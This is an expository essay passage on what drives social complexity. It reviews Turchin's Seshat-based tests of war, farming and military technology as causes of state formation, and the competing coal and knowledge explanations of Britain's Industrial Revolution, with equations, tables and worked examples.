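The remaining properties are fidelity, which teaching and writing improve, and diversity, which can conflict with connection. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, gave groups of six people a computer task in which the best solutions combined two different lines of development. In fully connected groups, everyone soon copied the same leader and the other line disappeared. Groups whose members had less contact kept both lines going, and some found solutions that no fully connected group found. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (2023) likewise treats contact as a way to combine the traditions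 of separate groups. A society may therefore innovate most when its communities are separate enough to develop their own ideas but meet often enough to exchange them.

This account explains where new knowledge comes from, which White's energy theory did not. But knowledge is not an independent cause either, because the number of minds producing it depends on the food supply. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) describes a loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. The economist Michael Kremer fitted a similar model to world population growth. Such a loop could explain why growth sped up over the millennia.

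### When accumulation began

Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault tried to date the start of cumulative culture in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene* (2024). They counted the steps needed to make the stone tools at 57 sites. To estimate what hominins could have made without accumulated knowledge, they looked at tools made by other primates, by inexperienced human knappers and by random flaking in experiments. None of these took more than six steps. Until about 1.8 million years ago, most ancient tools took between two and four steps, and over the next 1.2 million years the number reached seven at most. After about 600,000 years ago, it ranged from five to eighteen. Because this range extends well beyond six, Paige and Perreault conclude that our ancestors relied on cumulative culture by then.

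The date is a minimum, because earlier hominins may have accumulated knowledge about plants, hides or wooden tools, which rarely survive. The number of steps is also only one measure of complexity. *Complexity and technological evolution* (Vaesen and Houkes, 2017) lists nine and shows that they can give conflicting results. For example, a car with an automatic gearbox has more parts than one with a manual gearbox but is easier to drive. The paper concludes that the evidence available at the time could neither confirm nor refute a general rise in technological complexity, partly because researchers had chosen striking examples instead of representative samples. Paige and Perreault's long series of sites partly addresses this sampling problem, at least for stone tools.

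If their date is roughly right, people and their ancestors accumulated knowledge for nearly 600,000 years before anyone farmed, so the ability to accumulate knowledge cannot by itself explain why large societies arose when they did. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001), Richerson, Boyd and the anthropologist Robert Bettinger attributed the delay to the climate. The last ice age was dry and the air held little carbon dioxide, both of which slow plant growth, and the weather changed too abruptly for people to develop farming over many generations. After it ended, people in several parts of the world independently began to farm within a few thousand years. On this explanation, farming required both accumulated knowledge and a climate in which people could reliably get energy from plants.

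## Competition between societies as the driver, and the tests on historical data

Farming did not lead to large states everywhere, and where it did, they were slow to appear. *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) looked at 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE. The first state larger than 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland, most often appeared two thousand years after the adoption of farming. In 23 percent of the regions, no such state had formed by 1500 CE. Something besides farming must help explain where and when states grew.

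In *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), Peter Turchin argues that competition between societies, usually in the form of war, drove the rise of large, complex societies during the Holocene, the period since the last ice age. His theory, cultural multilevel selection, holds that war and the threat of war remove societies whose members cooperate badly. Those that survive tend to have larger populations, a central authority and specialised officials. In his account, farming provides the food and the people, but competition determines which institutions last.

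### Selection within and between societies

"Multilevel" refers to competition within societies and competition between them, which often favour opposite behaviours. Within a society, people who dodge taxes and military service do better than those who pay and fight, so selfish behaviour tends to spread. But a society with many taxpayers and soldiers tends to beat one with few.

Suppose two villages, Highfield and Lowfield, have 100 adults each. In Highfield 80 percent help with defence and in Lowfield 20 percent do, so half of the adults help overall. Over a generation the shirkers prosper, and the share of helpers falls by 5 percentage points in both villages, to 75 and 15 percent. If the villages stay the same size, the overall share drops to 45 percent. But if Highfield wins a war and ends up with 150 of the 200 adults, the overall share is (0.75 × 150 + 0.15 × 50) ÷ 200 = 60 percent.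 Helping has become more common overall, although it declined in each village.

For two groups that start out equal in size, the general formula is

change in cooperation = (f − ½)d − s

where f is the winner's final share of the population, d is the initial difference between the groups in their share of cooperators, and s is the share each group loses to shirking. In the example this is (0.75 − 0.5) × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.10. Deadlier weapons raise f, because the winner takes more. People who copy their neighbours become more like them and less like foreigners, which helps to keep d high. Laws that punish shirkers lower s. The theory therefore predicts that larger and better organised states will follow advances in military technology.

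People in losing societies need not die, because conquerors may absorb them or they may copy their enemies' institutions in time to avoid conquest. Turchin thinks this competition produced oppression and inequality as well as institutions that improved welfare.

*How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies* (Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann, 2016) proposes instead that people's ability to negotiate rules was a key driver of large-scale cooperation. Both accounts could be true if people negotiated many different institutions and war later eliminated the weaker ones. But if negotiation alone was enough, large states should have formed as readily in safe places as in dangerous ones, which would conflict with the account based on war.

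### What the Seshat study measured

Turchin and his colleagues began building the Seshat databank in 2011 to test theories of this kind. It contains coded information about past societies, from independent villages to empires. The 2022 study used 373 of these societies, dating from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They came from 35 areas, each roughly 100 kilometres across, such as Latium in Italy and the Finger Lakes in New York. The team chose the areas so that each of ten world regions had at least one where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between. For each area they recorded the society that occupied it at every century mark.

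They measured complexity in three ways. Social scale combines a society's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. Each extra point on this scale means a tenfold increase, so 3 corresponds to about a thousand people and 6 to about a million. Hierarchy is the average number of levels in the army, the administration and the pattern of settlements. Specialisation of government counts how many of 11 features a society had, including full-time bureaucrats, professional soldiers, a legal code and courts.

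None of these measures includes energy, so they avoid the circularity that makes Morris's index unsuitable for testing White's law. The study then tested 17 possible causes.

| Type of theory | Predictors |
|---|---|
| Farming | Tonnes of crop per hectare; years since farming became common |
| States provide useful services | Public works; irrigation; size of the largest settlement; markets; money; writing and records |
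| Size creates a need for government | Population; territory |
| Conflict within societies | Social classes; levels of hierarchy; reliance on grain instead of root crops |
| Religion | Belief in supernatural punishment for immorality; human sacrifice |
| Conflict between societies | Variety of military technology; iron weapons and cavalry |

Energy capture is not among them. The nearest measure is tonnes of crop per hectare, which the Seshat team estimated from historical yields, farming techniques, climate and the improvement of crops by selection.

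### Using one century to predict the next

Large states and sophisticated weapons often occur together, and either could have caused the other. Turchin and colleagues tried to find out which came first by using conditions at one century mark to predict complexity at the next. If weapons in 500 BCE help predict the size of states in 400 BCE, but size in 500 BCE does not help predict weapons in 400 BCE, weapons are the more likely cause.

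Large states usually stay large, so the equations include each society's own earlier score. A predictor counts only if it improves the forecast beyond what that score provides. The researchers also tested for influence from nearby areas, giving closer ones more weight, and from societies with related languages.

Seventeen predictors can be combined in 2¹⁷ = 131,072 ways. The study searched these combinations and ranked them by the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards accuracy but penalises each additional predictor.

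This is better than comparing societies at a single date, but it does not prove causation, because an unmeasured change such as better roads could bring new weapons first and larger states a century later. Steps of a hundred years also hide the order of faster changes. If a king conquers a valley and then arms his new subjects within twenty years, both changes appear at the same century mark. The authors say that the method cannot support absolute claims about causes.

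### Iron, horses and crops

Only farming and conflict between societies had consistent effects on all three measures. The table gives p-values for the four predictors that mattered most, all of which had positive effects. Each p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least this strong if the predictor made no difference.

| Predictor | Social scale | Hierarchy | Specialised government |
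|---|---|---|---|
| Iron weapons and cavalry | p < 0.000001 | p < 0.000001 | p < 0.000001 |
| Military technology | not significant | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Crop yield | p < 0.05 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Age of farming | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | not significant |

After a search through so many combinations, a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence, because some useless predictors will reach that level by luck. The result for iron and cavalry is far too strong to dismiss as luck. Models that combined farming with public services and trade did much worse, scoring between 23 and 63 points behind the best models on the criterion. By convention, a model more than 10 points behind has essentially no support.

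The best equations accounted for 89 to 92 percent of the variation in complexity, but much of that came from each society's earlier score. Without that score, they accounted for 58 to 71 percent.

P-values do not show how large an effect is. For that, Turchin and colleagues give the equation for social scale:

next S = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10Y + 0.00002A + 0.16M

Here S is social scale, Y is the yield in tonnes per hectare, and A is the number of years since farming became common. M is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry, 1 for a society with one of them, and 2 for a society with both. The equation omits random variation and the general measure of military technology, which had no significant effect on scale.

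When a society acquires both iron and cavalry, its scale rises by an extra 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 in the first century. The measure is logarithmic, so this roughly doubles the society's size (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1). An extra tonne per hectare adds 0.10, or about 26 percent, and a thousand more years of farming add 0.02, or about 5 percent.

These effects accumulate, because a larger society starts the next century from a higher base, until the negative S² term halts the growth. Setting next S equal to S shows where it stops:

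0.04S² − 0.2S + 0.24 = 0.10Y + 0.00002A + 0.16M

| Society | Right-hand side | Final scale | Approximate population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne per hectare, 3,000 years of farming, no iron or cavalry | 0.16 | 4.6 | 36,000 |
| The same with 2,000 more years of farming | 0.20 | 4.8 | 62,000 |
| The same with 1 more tonne per hectare | 0.26 | 5.1 | 125,000 |
| The same with iron and cavalry | 0.48 | 6.0 | 1,000,000 |

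Each of the last three rows changes one thing from the first. The populations are very rough because the published coefficients are rounded, but the ratios between them are more reliable. Iron and cavalry together eventually make a society around 25 times larger, while an extra tonne of grain per hectare makes it about three times larger. Three extra tonnes would have nearly as large an effect as iron and cavalry, but the highest yields in the data are only about three tonnes per hectare. Military change therefore made more difference partly because societies varied more in their weapons than in their harvests.

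The equation also fits the timing of the largest empires. It predicts that a society that acquires iron and cavalry completes about two-thirds of its growth within four centuries. In each major part of Eurasia, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did. The largest empires then reached about 3 million square kilometres and fluctuated around that size for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder weapons spread.

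The origin of mounted warfare strengthens the case that horses were a cause of large states. Stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas developed it first, and large states got it from them. China put great effort into obtaining enough horses. Large states could not have been the original cause of cavalry, although they might still have adopted it more readily than small ones.

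Hawaii is a smaller example. When Captain Cook arrived in 1778, several chiefdoms ruled the islands. Soon after Western weapons became available, Kamehameha I used them to unite the whole archipelago. There was no comparable breakthrough in farming, which suggests that weapons contributed more than food to unification, though Kamehameha also gained foreign ships and advisers.

### Missing evidence and the measurement of war

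The worst setback for research based on Seshat was the retraction of a paper on religion. In 2019, several of the databank's founders reported in *Nature* that complex societies appeared before belief in gods who punish immorality. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) recount in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* how Bret Beheim and colleagues found that most of the relevant data were missing and that the founders had treated the gaps as evidence that such beliefs were absent. When Beheim's team used only the observed data, or filled the gaps by a standard method, the beliefs appeared before complex societies. *Nature* published the retraction in 2021.

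In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) replied to three critiques of the paper. They said it had never claimed that moralizing gods played a decisive part in the growth of complex societies, and that they had tested that idea and found it unsupported. This corrects a misreading of their conclusion but does not show that the original dating was right. The 2022 study also found no significant effect of belief in supernatural punishment.

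For most missing values, the 2022 study used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with a range of plausible values so that the uncertainty carries over into the results. Its measure of military technology instead adds up scores for 46 types of weapon, armour, fortification and other military equipment, and treats each as absent if there is no evidence that a society used it. Large literate states leave more evidence than small villages do, so this rule could undercount the villages' equipment more than the states'. The authors explain that they wanted to measure the weapons people used rather than the weapons they knew about, but a lack of evidence does not establish that a weapon went unused. This problem affects their main result less, because the dates for iron and cavalry come from separate data on how each spread.

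Military technology may also not be a good measure of war, since a well-armed state might be at peace because its neighbours are afraid of it. The Seshat team tried to record the harm done by wars directly, using 17 indicators, but could not find enough information for most societies. Where they could, the correlation between military technology and the severity of war was above 0.9. This supports using military technology as a measure for well-documented societies, but those may not resemble the rest. Turchin and colleagues add that they were less interested in deaths than in how much people invested in preparing for a dangerous enemy.

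Iron and horses also had peaceful uses. Iron axes cleared forests, iron ploughs turned heavier soil, and mounted messengers could carry orders to distant provinces. If these uses made states larger, the equation would wrongly attribute their growth to war. The study could not separate the effects of iron from those of cavalry, but the delay before very large empires appeared varied far more after iron than after horses. This makes better farming tools an unlikely explanation for most of the effect, but it does not rule out faster communication.

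Even if war is the cause, selection for cooperation may not be the mechanism. A ruler with cavalry can conquer a larger area because his troops travel further, even if his subjects cooperate no better than the people they defeat. The 2022 results support theories of war in general more than they support cultural multilevel selection. To test that theory, researchers would need to know how well rival societies cooperated before they fought and which of them survived.

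### The Incas and the 2026 reviews

The Inca empire is the hardest case for an explanation based on iron and horses, because it had neither yet became the only empire in the Americas to exceed a million square kilometres. The Aztecs had effective weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people but controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. Turchin and colleagues attribute the difference to transport, since the Incas had llamas to carry supplies while Aztec armies had to move theirs on foot.

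Scheidel finds this explanation inadequate for such a vast and diverse empire. The timing is also a problem, because Andean people had kept llamas for thousands of years before the Incas expanded in the fifteenth century. Llamas may explain why a large empire was possible in the Andes, but not why it formed when it did. Scheidel raises the case to show why quantitative researchers and historians need each other, and says he is not assessing the substance of Turchin's book. He is sympathetic to the approach, and points to a simulation by James Bennett that used very few assumptions and reproduced much of the pattern of state formation in Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The simulation shows that a simple mechanism could have produced the pattern, though a different one might have produced it too.

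Other contributors to the same 2026 symposium on the book questioned whether the associations show causation. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos list the archaeologist Gary Feinman, the economist Oded Galor and Nikolay Kradin, who works on the origins of states, among critics who doubt that patterns across many societies can support Turchin's causal conclusions. Feinman and Kradin co-authored the 2022 study, so they were familiar with the data.

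Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, suggests that the ways people obtained food first encouraged cooperative habits in some societies more than in others, and that conflict and social stratification later produced large-scale cooperation where those habits already existed. This could explain why similar military threats had different effects in different places. Galor also gives subsistence a larger role than Turchin does, because Turchin treats farming mainly as a source of people and resources.

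Turchin acknowledges in *Peter Turchin's new book* that the theory remains controversial, but he calls competition between societies the most important driver in the 2022 results. Independent tests would help settle the dispute. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 127 works on this kind of mathematical history. Turchin wrote or co-wrote more than a third of them, and about 30 percent engaged with the Seshat databank. An error in how Seshat codes the past could therefore affect a large part of the field.

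### Where military technology comes from

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) used the same 373 societies to study what produces the weapons that may help states to grow. They found that military technology advanced more when the world's population was larger, in places closer to the trade routes between eastern and western Eurasia, and after the arrival of iron and horse riding. A society's own population, territory and system of government made little difference.

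Iron and transport animals count towards the overall score for military technology, so they could have predicted it by definition. To avoid this, the researchers also tested a narrower score that covers only projectiles, hand weapons, armour and fortifications.

These findings fit the idea of the collective brain. Steppe riders and Chinese armourers could build on each other's inventions without any one state having to be large. On this view, the competition theory depends on the knowledge theory, because war selects among societies that fight with weapons developed by a much wider network of people.

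However, world population is a crude measure of that network, because before 1492 an inventor in Peru could not have influenced one in Persia. World population also rose through most of the period, so it would correlate with almost anything else that rose over time. Distance from the trade routes is better evidence because it differs between places at the same date.

The sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that "war made the state and the state made war". The 2021 study found little sign that larger or better governed states developed better weapons, which supports the first half of his claim over the second. But this only partly tests the second half, because states can start more wars without developing better weapons.

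### A test using family trees of societies

In *Novel phylogenetic methods reveal that resource-use intensification drives the evolution of "complex" societies*, Ringen, Martin and Jaeggi (2021) used a different method to test whether changes in subsistence came before changes in social organisation. They placed 186 nonindustrial societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, on a family tree whose branch lengths represent time. Biologists use such trees to infer the traits of extinct ancestors from those of living species. If societies that inherited intensive farming later developed more hierarchy than their relatives did, farming probably came first.

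The researchers first compared several ways of grouping the traits. A model in which farming directly caused everything else fitted badly, and so did one with a single underlying level of complexity. The best simple model had two parts. The first, intensified resource use, covers farming, food storage, settled living, dense populations, towns and less reliance on hunting. The second, technological and social differentiation, covers specialised work, social classes, political organisation, money, writing and transport. The two were correlated at 0.64, so each could change to some extent without the other.

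Given the data, the probability that intensified resource use led to more differentiation was above 0.99. The probability of the reverse effect was 0.77. Ringen and colleagues conclude that the influence ran in only one direction, but 0.77 is too high to rule out the other. The evidence shows that intensification often led to differentiation, but governments may also have encouraged intensification.

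This study counts dense populations and towns as resource use, although most other researchers would call them part of social complexity. The result therefore does not mean that better food production came before every kind of social growth. It also does not contradict Turchin, because the study does not measure war.

It does cover societies that Seshat largely misses. The Calusa of Florida had specialised crafts without farming, and coastal Peruvian burials suggest long-standing inequality among people who lived from the sea. Turchin and his colleagues accept that their databank should include more such fishing societies. Adding them might weaken the estimated effect of farming, though these societies stayed far smaller than the largest farming states.

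### Graeber and Wengrow's objection

In *The Dawn of Everything*, Graeber and Wengrow reject the idea of a single path from small, equal bands to large, unequal states. Gregory (2023), in *History and Politics as If We Still Lived in the Holocene*, describes the book as an attempt to undermine theories of stages, especially any that make the outcome seem inevitable. Graeber and Wengrow hold that people deliberately experimented with different kinds of society and that the important question is how they lost the freedom to do so.

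Graeber and Wengrow point to some Plains peoples of North America who gave certain men the power to punish others during the annual buffalo hunt and took it away afterward. They also cite settlements in Ukraine from around 4000 BCE, where thousands of people lived without any known palace or central administration. At Teotihuacan in Mexico, most inhabitants eventually lived in well-built apartment compounds, which they interpret as a turn away from rule by kings.

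If these interpretations are right, people can farm or live in cities without accepting rulers. The archaeology is uncertain because the absence of a palace does not prove that nobody was in charge. But a few sound cases would be enough to refute a theory of fixed stages.

Graeber and Wengrow's evidence is a weaker objection to cultural multilevel selection, which needs many kinds of society to exist before competition can select among them. The theory predicts that states will displace the alternatives on average and over a long time, which is consistent with almost everyone now living in a state. Graeber and Wengrow show convincingly that people had other options, but they explain much less clearly why those options became so rare.

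Turchin's book does not mention them. Scheidel thinks this reasonable, because they refuse even to acknowledge Turchin's kind of research. Still, Turchin missed an opportunity, since Seshat records size and hierarchy separately and could be used to check how often large settlements had few levels of authority. Scheidel reports that in Turchin's book, a single scale of complexity captures 79 percent of the variation among 536 societies. This is strong evidence of a common pattern, but it does not rule out societies that were large in some respects and simple in others. The two-part model of Ringen and colleagues supports the same conclusion.

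### What the tests imply for energy

These results cannot confirm or refute White's law, because none of the studies measured energy capture. Crop yield is a poor substitute, since it is closer to the total energy available from land than to energy per person, and it leaves out firewood, draught animals, wind and water.

The tests count against any theory in which more food is enough to produce a state. Crop yields had a positive effect, but iron and cavalry had a larger one over the range that societies experienced, and many farming regions went for thousands of years without a large state. The evidence for energy as a precondition is stronger. Crop yields and how long a region had farmed both helped predict complexity, and in the family-tree study intensified resource use usually came first.

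Horses turn grass, which people cannot eat, into speed and pulling power, and White treated domesticated animals as an early stage in the growth of energy use. A defender of White could therefore count warhorses as evidence for his theory. But an army's horses were few compared with the population that fed the army, so they cannot have added much to energy per person. If they made empires possible, it was because of how soldiers used that energy.

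The 2022 study also found that more specialised governments were followed by somewhat higher crop yields. This weak link was the only sign that causation ran in both directions. The finding fits Tainter's argument that societies often organise first and find the energy afterwards, for instance when officials have canals dug.

A direct test of White's theory would add estimates of energy per person in each century to Seshat, alongside yields and weapons. If energy predicted the growth of states even among societies with the same weapons, the theory would gain support it now lacks. If it did not, energy would look more like a limit on the size of states than the reason they grew.

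## Coal or ideas: what the Industrial Revolution shows

The Industrial Revolution is a better test of the energy and knowledge theories than the rise of states, because far more records survive. It began in Britain in the later eighteenth century, when machines and factories started to replace handwork, and it led to sustained growth in income per person. Historians can study it through censuses, coal leases, wage records and the sizes of about two thousand towns.

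If energy was the main driver of growth, the supply of coal should explain where and when growth began. If knowledge was the main driver, growth should have begun where skilled workers and useful science were most plentiful, and skilled people without coal should have found substitutes. Britain had both coal and skills, so its success alone cannot show which mattered more.

The simplest versions of the coal and ideas theories do not fit the dates and places of the Industrial Revolution well. The historian John Nef (1977) thought that Britain's switch from wood to coal led to the Industrial Revolution, but he dated the switch to between 1550 and 1700, long before income growth sped up. Science alone does not explain Britain's lead either. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) notes that the leading theorists of machinery in the late eighteenth century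 lived in France.

### The case for coal

*Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) quotes several of Wrigley's figures on how tightly land limited an organic economy. Making 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland, so people could afford iron only for small objects. By 1800, replacing the energy from English coal mines would have taken 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the country's area. Wrigley regarded coal as necessary for the Industrial Revolution, but not sufficient.

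In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz used coal to explain why Europe industrialised before China. He argued that the most advanced parts of Europe and China were about equally prosperous in the eighteenth century. Britain's coal lay close to its busiest regions, while most of China's lay in the north, far from the rich south. Colonies also eased Britain's shortage of land. Pomeranz calculated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of sheep pasture.

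The economic historian Robert Allen added that British wages were high and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that used coal to save labour. Suppose an engine burns 5 tons of coal a year and saves 100 days of work. Where a day's work costs 12 pence and a ton of coal costs 60 pence, the engine saves 1,200 pence in wages and burns 300 pence worth of coal. Where a day's work costs 8 pence and a ton of coal costs 200 pence, it saves 800 pence in wages but burns 1,000 pence worth of coal, so an equally clever inventor there would have had no reason to build it.

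David Stern and Astrid Kander put energy into a standard model of economic growth in 2012 and fitted it to two centuries of Swedish data. In simplified form,

Y = [(1 − γ)X^φ + γE^φ]^(1/φ)

Here Y is output, X combines labour and capital, E is the useful energy supplied, and γ is the weight given to energy. The exponent φ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Stern and Kander found that substitution was difficult, which means φ is negative. With φ = −1 and equal weights, for example, the formula becomes Y = 2 ÷ (1/X + 1/E).

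| Energy (E) | Labour and capital (X) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.90 |

When energy is scarce, doubling labour and capital raises output by only a third, and no further increase in them can take output above 2. When energy is plentiful, the same doubling raises output by 83 percent, while doubling energy adds about 5 percent. Energy can therefore seem unimportant in a rich economy because it is abundant. In the Swedish data, growing energy supplies were a major source of growth until about 1950, after which technology that made workers more productive mattered most. But the model takes the growth of energy supplies as given, so it can show that economic growth needed energy but not what made that energy available.

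### The case for useful knowledge

The economic historian Joel Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for identifying the conditions for sustained growth through technological progress. He distinguishes knowledge of how to do something from knowledge of why it works. Craftsmen had long improved their techniques by trial and error, but without knowing why a technique worked, they could not easily tell what else to try, and progress soon stalled. In his account, the eighteenth century brought scientists and craftsmen into closer contact, so that explanations led to new techniques and working machines raised new scientific questions.

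On this view, scarcity influences which inventions people pursue but does not give them the ability to invent. Mokyr argued that without coal, the ingenuity spent on using it would have gone into replacing it. He pointed to Ireland, which imported British coal at two to two and a half times the British price. Outside metalworking, fuel accounted for at most 4 percent of costs there, and Ireland's lower wages should have more than offset the higher price of coal. But coal was a small share of costs because it was so cheap, which does not prove that an industry could manage without it. Fernihough and O'Rourke cite Theo Balderston's finding that British cotton manufacturers burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton between 1875 and 1884.

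Clark and Jacks made the most detailed attempt to measure coal's contribution in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, an early draft of an article they published in 2007. They started from the rents that mine operators paid to landowners. If miners were about to exhaust the cheap seams, owners of those seams could have waited for the price to rise. An owner should leave the coal in the ground when

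expected future price − cost ≥ (price now − cost) × (1 + r)

where r is the annual return on other investments and the future price is next year's. Clark and Jacks simulated a coalfield whose costs rose steeply as miners dug deeper, and found that rents in the 1740s would have been about 42 percent of the price at the pit. More than 200 leases from north-east England show rents averaging only about 10 percent. Landowners evidently did not expect costs to rise much. Clark and Jacks conclude that mines could have expanded at any time before 1760, and that output grew later mainly because demand rose and transport and taxes became cheaper.

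They then estimated how much poorer England would have been under different conditions.

| Imagined change | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| No improvement in mining productivity | 0.2% of output in the 1860s |
| All coal arrives by sea, at the cost of the Newcastle–London voyage | 3.9% of GDP |
| No coal in Europe, and households burn Baltic firewood | up to 2% of GDP |
| Industry also replaces its coal with firewood | at least another 4% of GDP |
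| No revolution in textile production | at least 23% of output per person |

The first two estimates show convincingly that England did not need fast progress in mining, or to own the coal it burned. But they don't show that it could have done without coal. Low rents show that coal was abundant, and an abundant resource can still be indispensable, as air is.

The estimates for a Europe without coal are much weaker. Clark and Jacks estimate that an acre of English woodland could replace 0.87 tons of coal a year. English households burned about 22 million tons a year in the 1860s, roughly 35 percent of the total. Replacing all the coal burned, including by industry, would have taken some 72 million acres, more than the whole area of Great Britain. The estimates assume that Baltic forests could meet much of this demand without a steep rise in the price of wood. Clark and Jacks acknowledge that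 costs would probably have risen, and call their conclusion about a Europe without coal no more than an interesting suggestion.

### Cities near coalfields

Fernihough and O'Rourke tested coal's importance across Europe. Income figures do not exist for most places, so they used the populations of 2,147 cities between 1300 and 1900 and measured how far each lay from the nearest of 124 coalfields. They asked whether being close to coal began to matter once people had the new technologies for using it:

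ln(population) = city effect + year effect + b × ln(closeness to coal) × after + controls

The "after" term is 0 before the technologies arrived and 1 afterwards. The city effect accounts for lasting advantages, such as being a capital, and the year effect accounts for growth common to all cities. The controls include rivers, coasts, climate, state borders and how well the land suited potatoes.

Companies might have developed coalfields because growing cities stood nearby. To guard against this, the study also used closeness to Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal and formed about 300 million years ago, so cities could not have affected their location. This gives a b of 0.208 with 1750 as the starting date. A city 10 kilometres from coal would then gain about 1.6 times as much in size as one 100 kilometres away, since 10^0.208 ≈ 1.6.

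Century-by-century estimates show no consistent effect of coal on growth before 1800, but a clear effect in the nineteenth century. Without British cities in the sample, the effect appears later, as expected if the technologies spread from Britain. This is strong evidence that coal influenced where growth happened. It also fits the knowledge theory, because the coal had always been there, and cities benefited from it only after people learned new ways to use it.

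Fernihough and O'Rourke also calculated what share of urban growth between 1750 and 1900 they could attribute to the coal-using technologies.

| Cities | Direct measure of closeness to coal | Using Carboniferous rock |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 61% |
| Outside the United Kingdom | 11% | 43% |

These shares are less reliable than the pattern. The researchers multiplied their measure of closeness by 10,000 for convenience, so their imaginary world without a coal effect treats every city as if it were 10,000 kilometres from a coalfield, slightly further than London is from Tokyo. If the baseline were 1,000 kilometres, b would not change, but each city in that imaginary world would be 1.6 times larger, and coal would explain much less of the growth. In the abstract of the version they published in 2021, Fernihough and O'Rourke report faster growth near coalfields after 1750 but give no share.

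The comparison also cannot fully separate new growth from existing businesses moving. If a factory owner moves from a distant town to a coalfield, the gap between the two places widens even though total output may hardly change.

### Skills and wages in English counties

Kelly and colleagues looked more closely at the early decades, comparing England's 41 counties to explain why the share of men working in textiles in 1831 varied among them. No one had counted skilled workers before industrialisation, so they used the 1851 census to find mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 and over, and traced them to the counties where they were born. Most would have trained in the 1790s.

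These skills, together with wages in the 1760s and access to markets, explain 70 percent of the variation in textile employment. The estimated elasticity is 2 for skills and −6 for wages. The share of men working in textiles would therefore be about 21 percent higher in a county with 10 percent more skilled workers (1.1² = 1.21), and about 44 percent lower in one with wages 10 percent higher (1.1⁻⁶ ≈ 0.56). Literacy, the number of banks and closeness to coal had no explanatory power.

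Skilled men might have moved to places where textile mills were already growing. To test for this, Kelly and colleagues used the mid-eighteenth-century price of a watchmaking apprenticeship, which they expected to be lower where metalworkers were plentiful. The results barely changed. Skills and low wages did little to explain where shoemaking, food processing and other trades with unchanging technology were located, which suggests that the skills mattered because of the new machines.

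The finding on wages conflicts with Allen's theory, at least within England, since industry grew in the low-wage north and declined in the high-wage south. Allen mainly compares countries, so the county results do not refute his theory outright. But Kelly and colleagues argue that English labourers were productive enough to be no more expensive than French ones, and that highly skilled workers were considerably cheaper in England.

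The result for coal is less damaging to the energy theory than it first seems. Early textile machines needed little power, and in 1800 steam powered the spinning of at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton. Installing water power cost mills about a quarter as much per horsepower as installing steam. A study of textiles up to 1831 therefore examines an industry and a period in which coal should have mattered least as a source of power. Kelly and colleagues agree that local coal was necessary for heavy metalworking, though not sufficient.

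Coal may also have created the skills that Kelly and colleagues credit. For centuries, cheap coal had heated the forges and furnaces of Birmingham, Sheffield and the Liverpool area, where smiths, founders and watchmakers learned their trades. In an equation that includes both skills and distance to coal, this indirect influence of coal is counted as an effect of skills. Kelly and colleagues make this historical argument themselves, calling Britain's coal vital as a source of cheap heat.

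### How the steam engine joined knowledge and energy

Thomas Newcomen's engine, first used in 1712 to pump water out of mines, filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Newcomen had the idea before 1710 but could not make the pump work properly until Birmingham's metalworkers helped him.

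Newcomen's engine wasted most of its fuel because each stroke cooled the cylinder, and the steam for the next stroke had to reheat it. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. His experimental engine of 1768 had a flimsy, badly fitting cylinder, and he made little progress until he moved to Birmingham in 1774, where he could draw on better craftsmen. Engineers in Cornwall later got more work from the steam by raising its pressure and letting it expand in the cylinder.

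The next table compares the coal each type of engine needed to produce 10 horsepower for ten hours. The fuel figures are rounded historical estimates. The prices come from Clark and Jacks and are for the 1740s, when coal cost about 5 shillings a ton at the north-eastern pits and 23 in London.

| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Energy turned into work | Fuel cost at the pit | Fuel cost in London |
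|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, 1720s | 45 lb | 0.5% | 10s | 46s |
| Improved Newcomen, 1770s | 18 lb | 1.2% | 4s | 18s |
| Watt, 1780s | 9 lb | 2.4% | 2s | 9s |
| Cornish, 1840s | 3 lb | 7% | 0.7s | 3s |

At these prices, fuelling a Watt engine in London cost less than fuelling an early Newcomen engine at the pithead. Newcomen's engine made most sense at a coal mine, where fuel was almost free. This supports Allen's view that cheap coal made an inefficient engine worth using at first. Better knowledge then made steam power worth using far from the mines. Some of the best improvements came from Cornwall, which had no coal of its own and so had a strong reason to save it. This supports Mokyr's view that scarcity directs invention as readily as abundance does.

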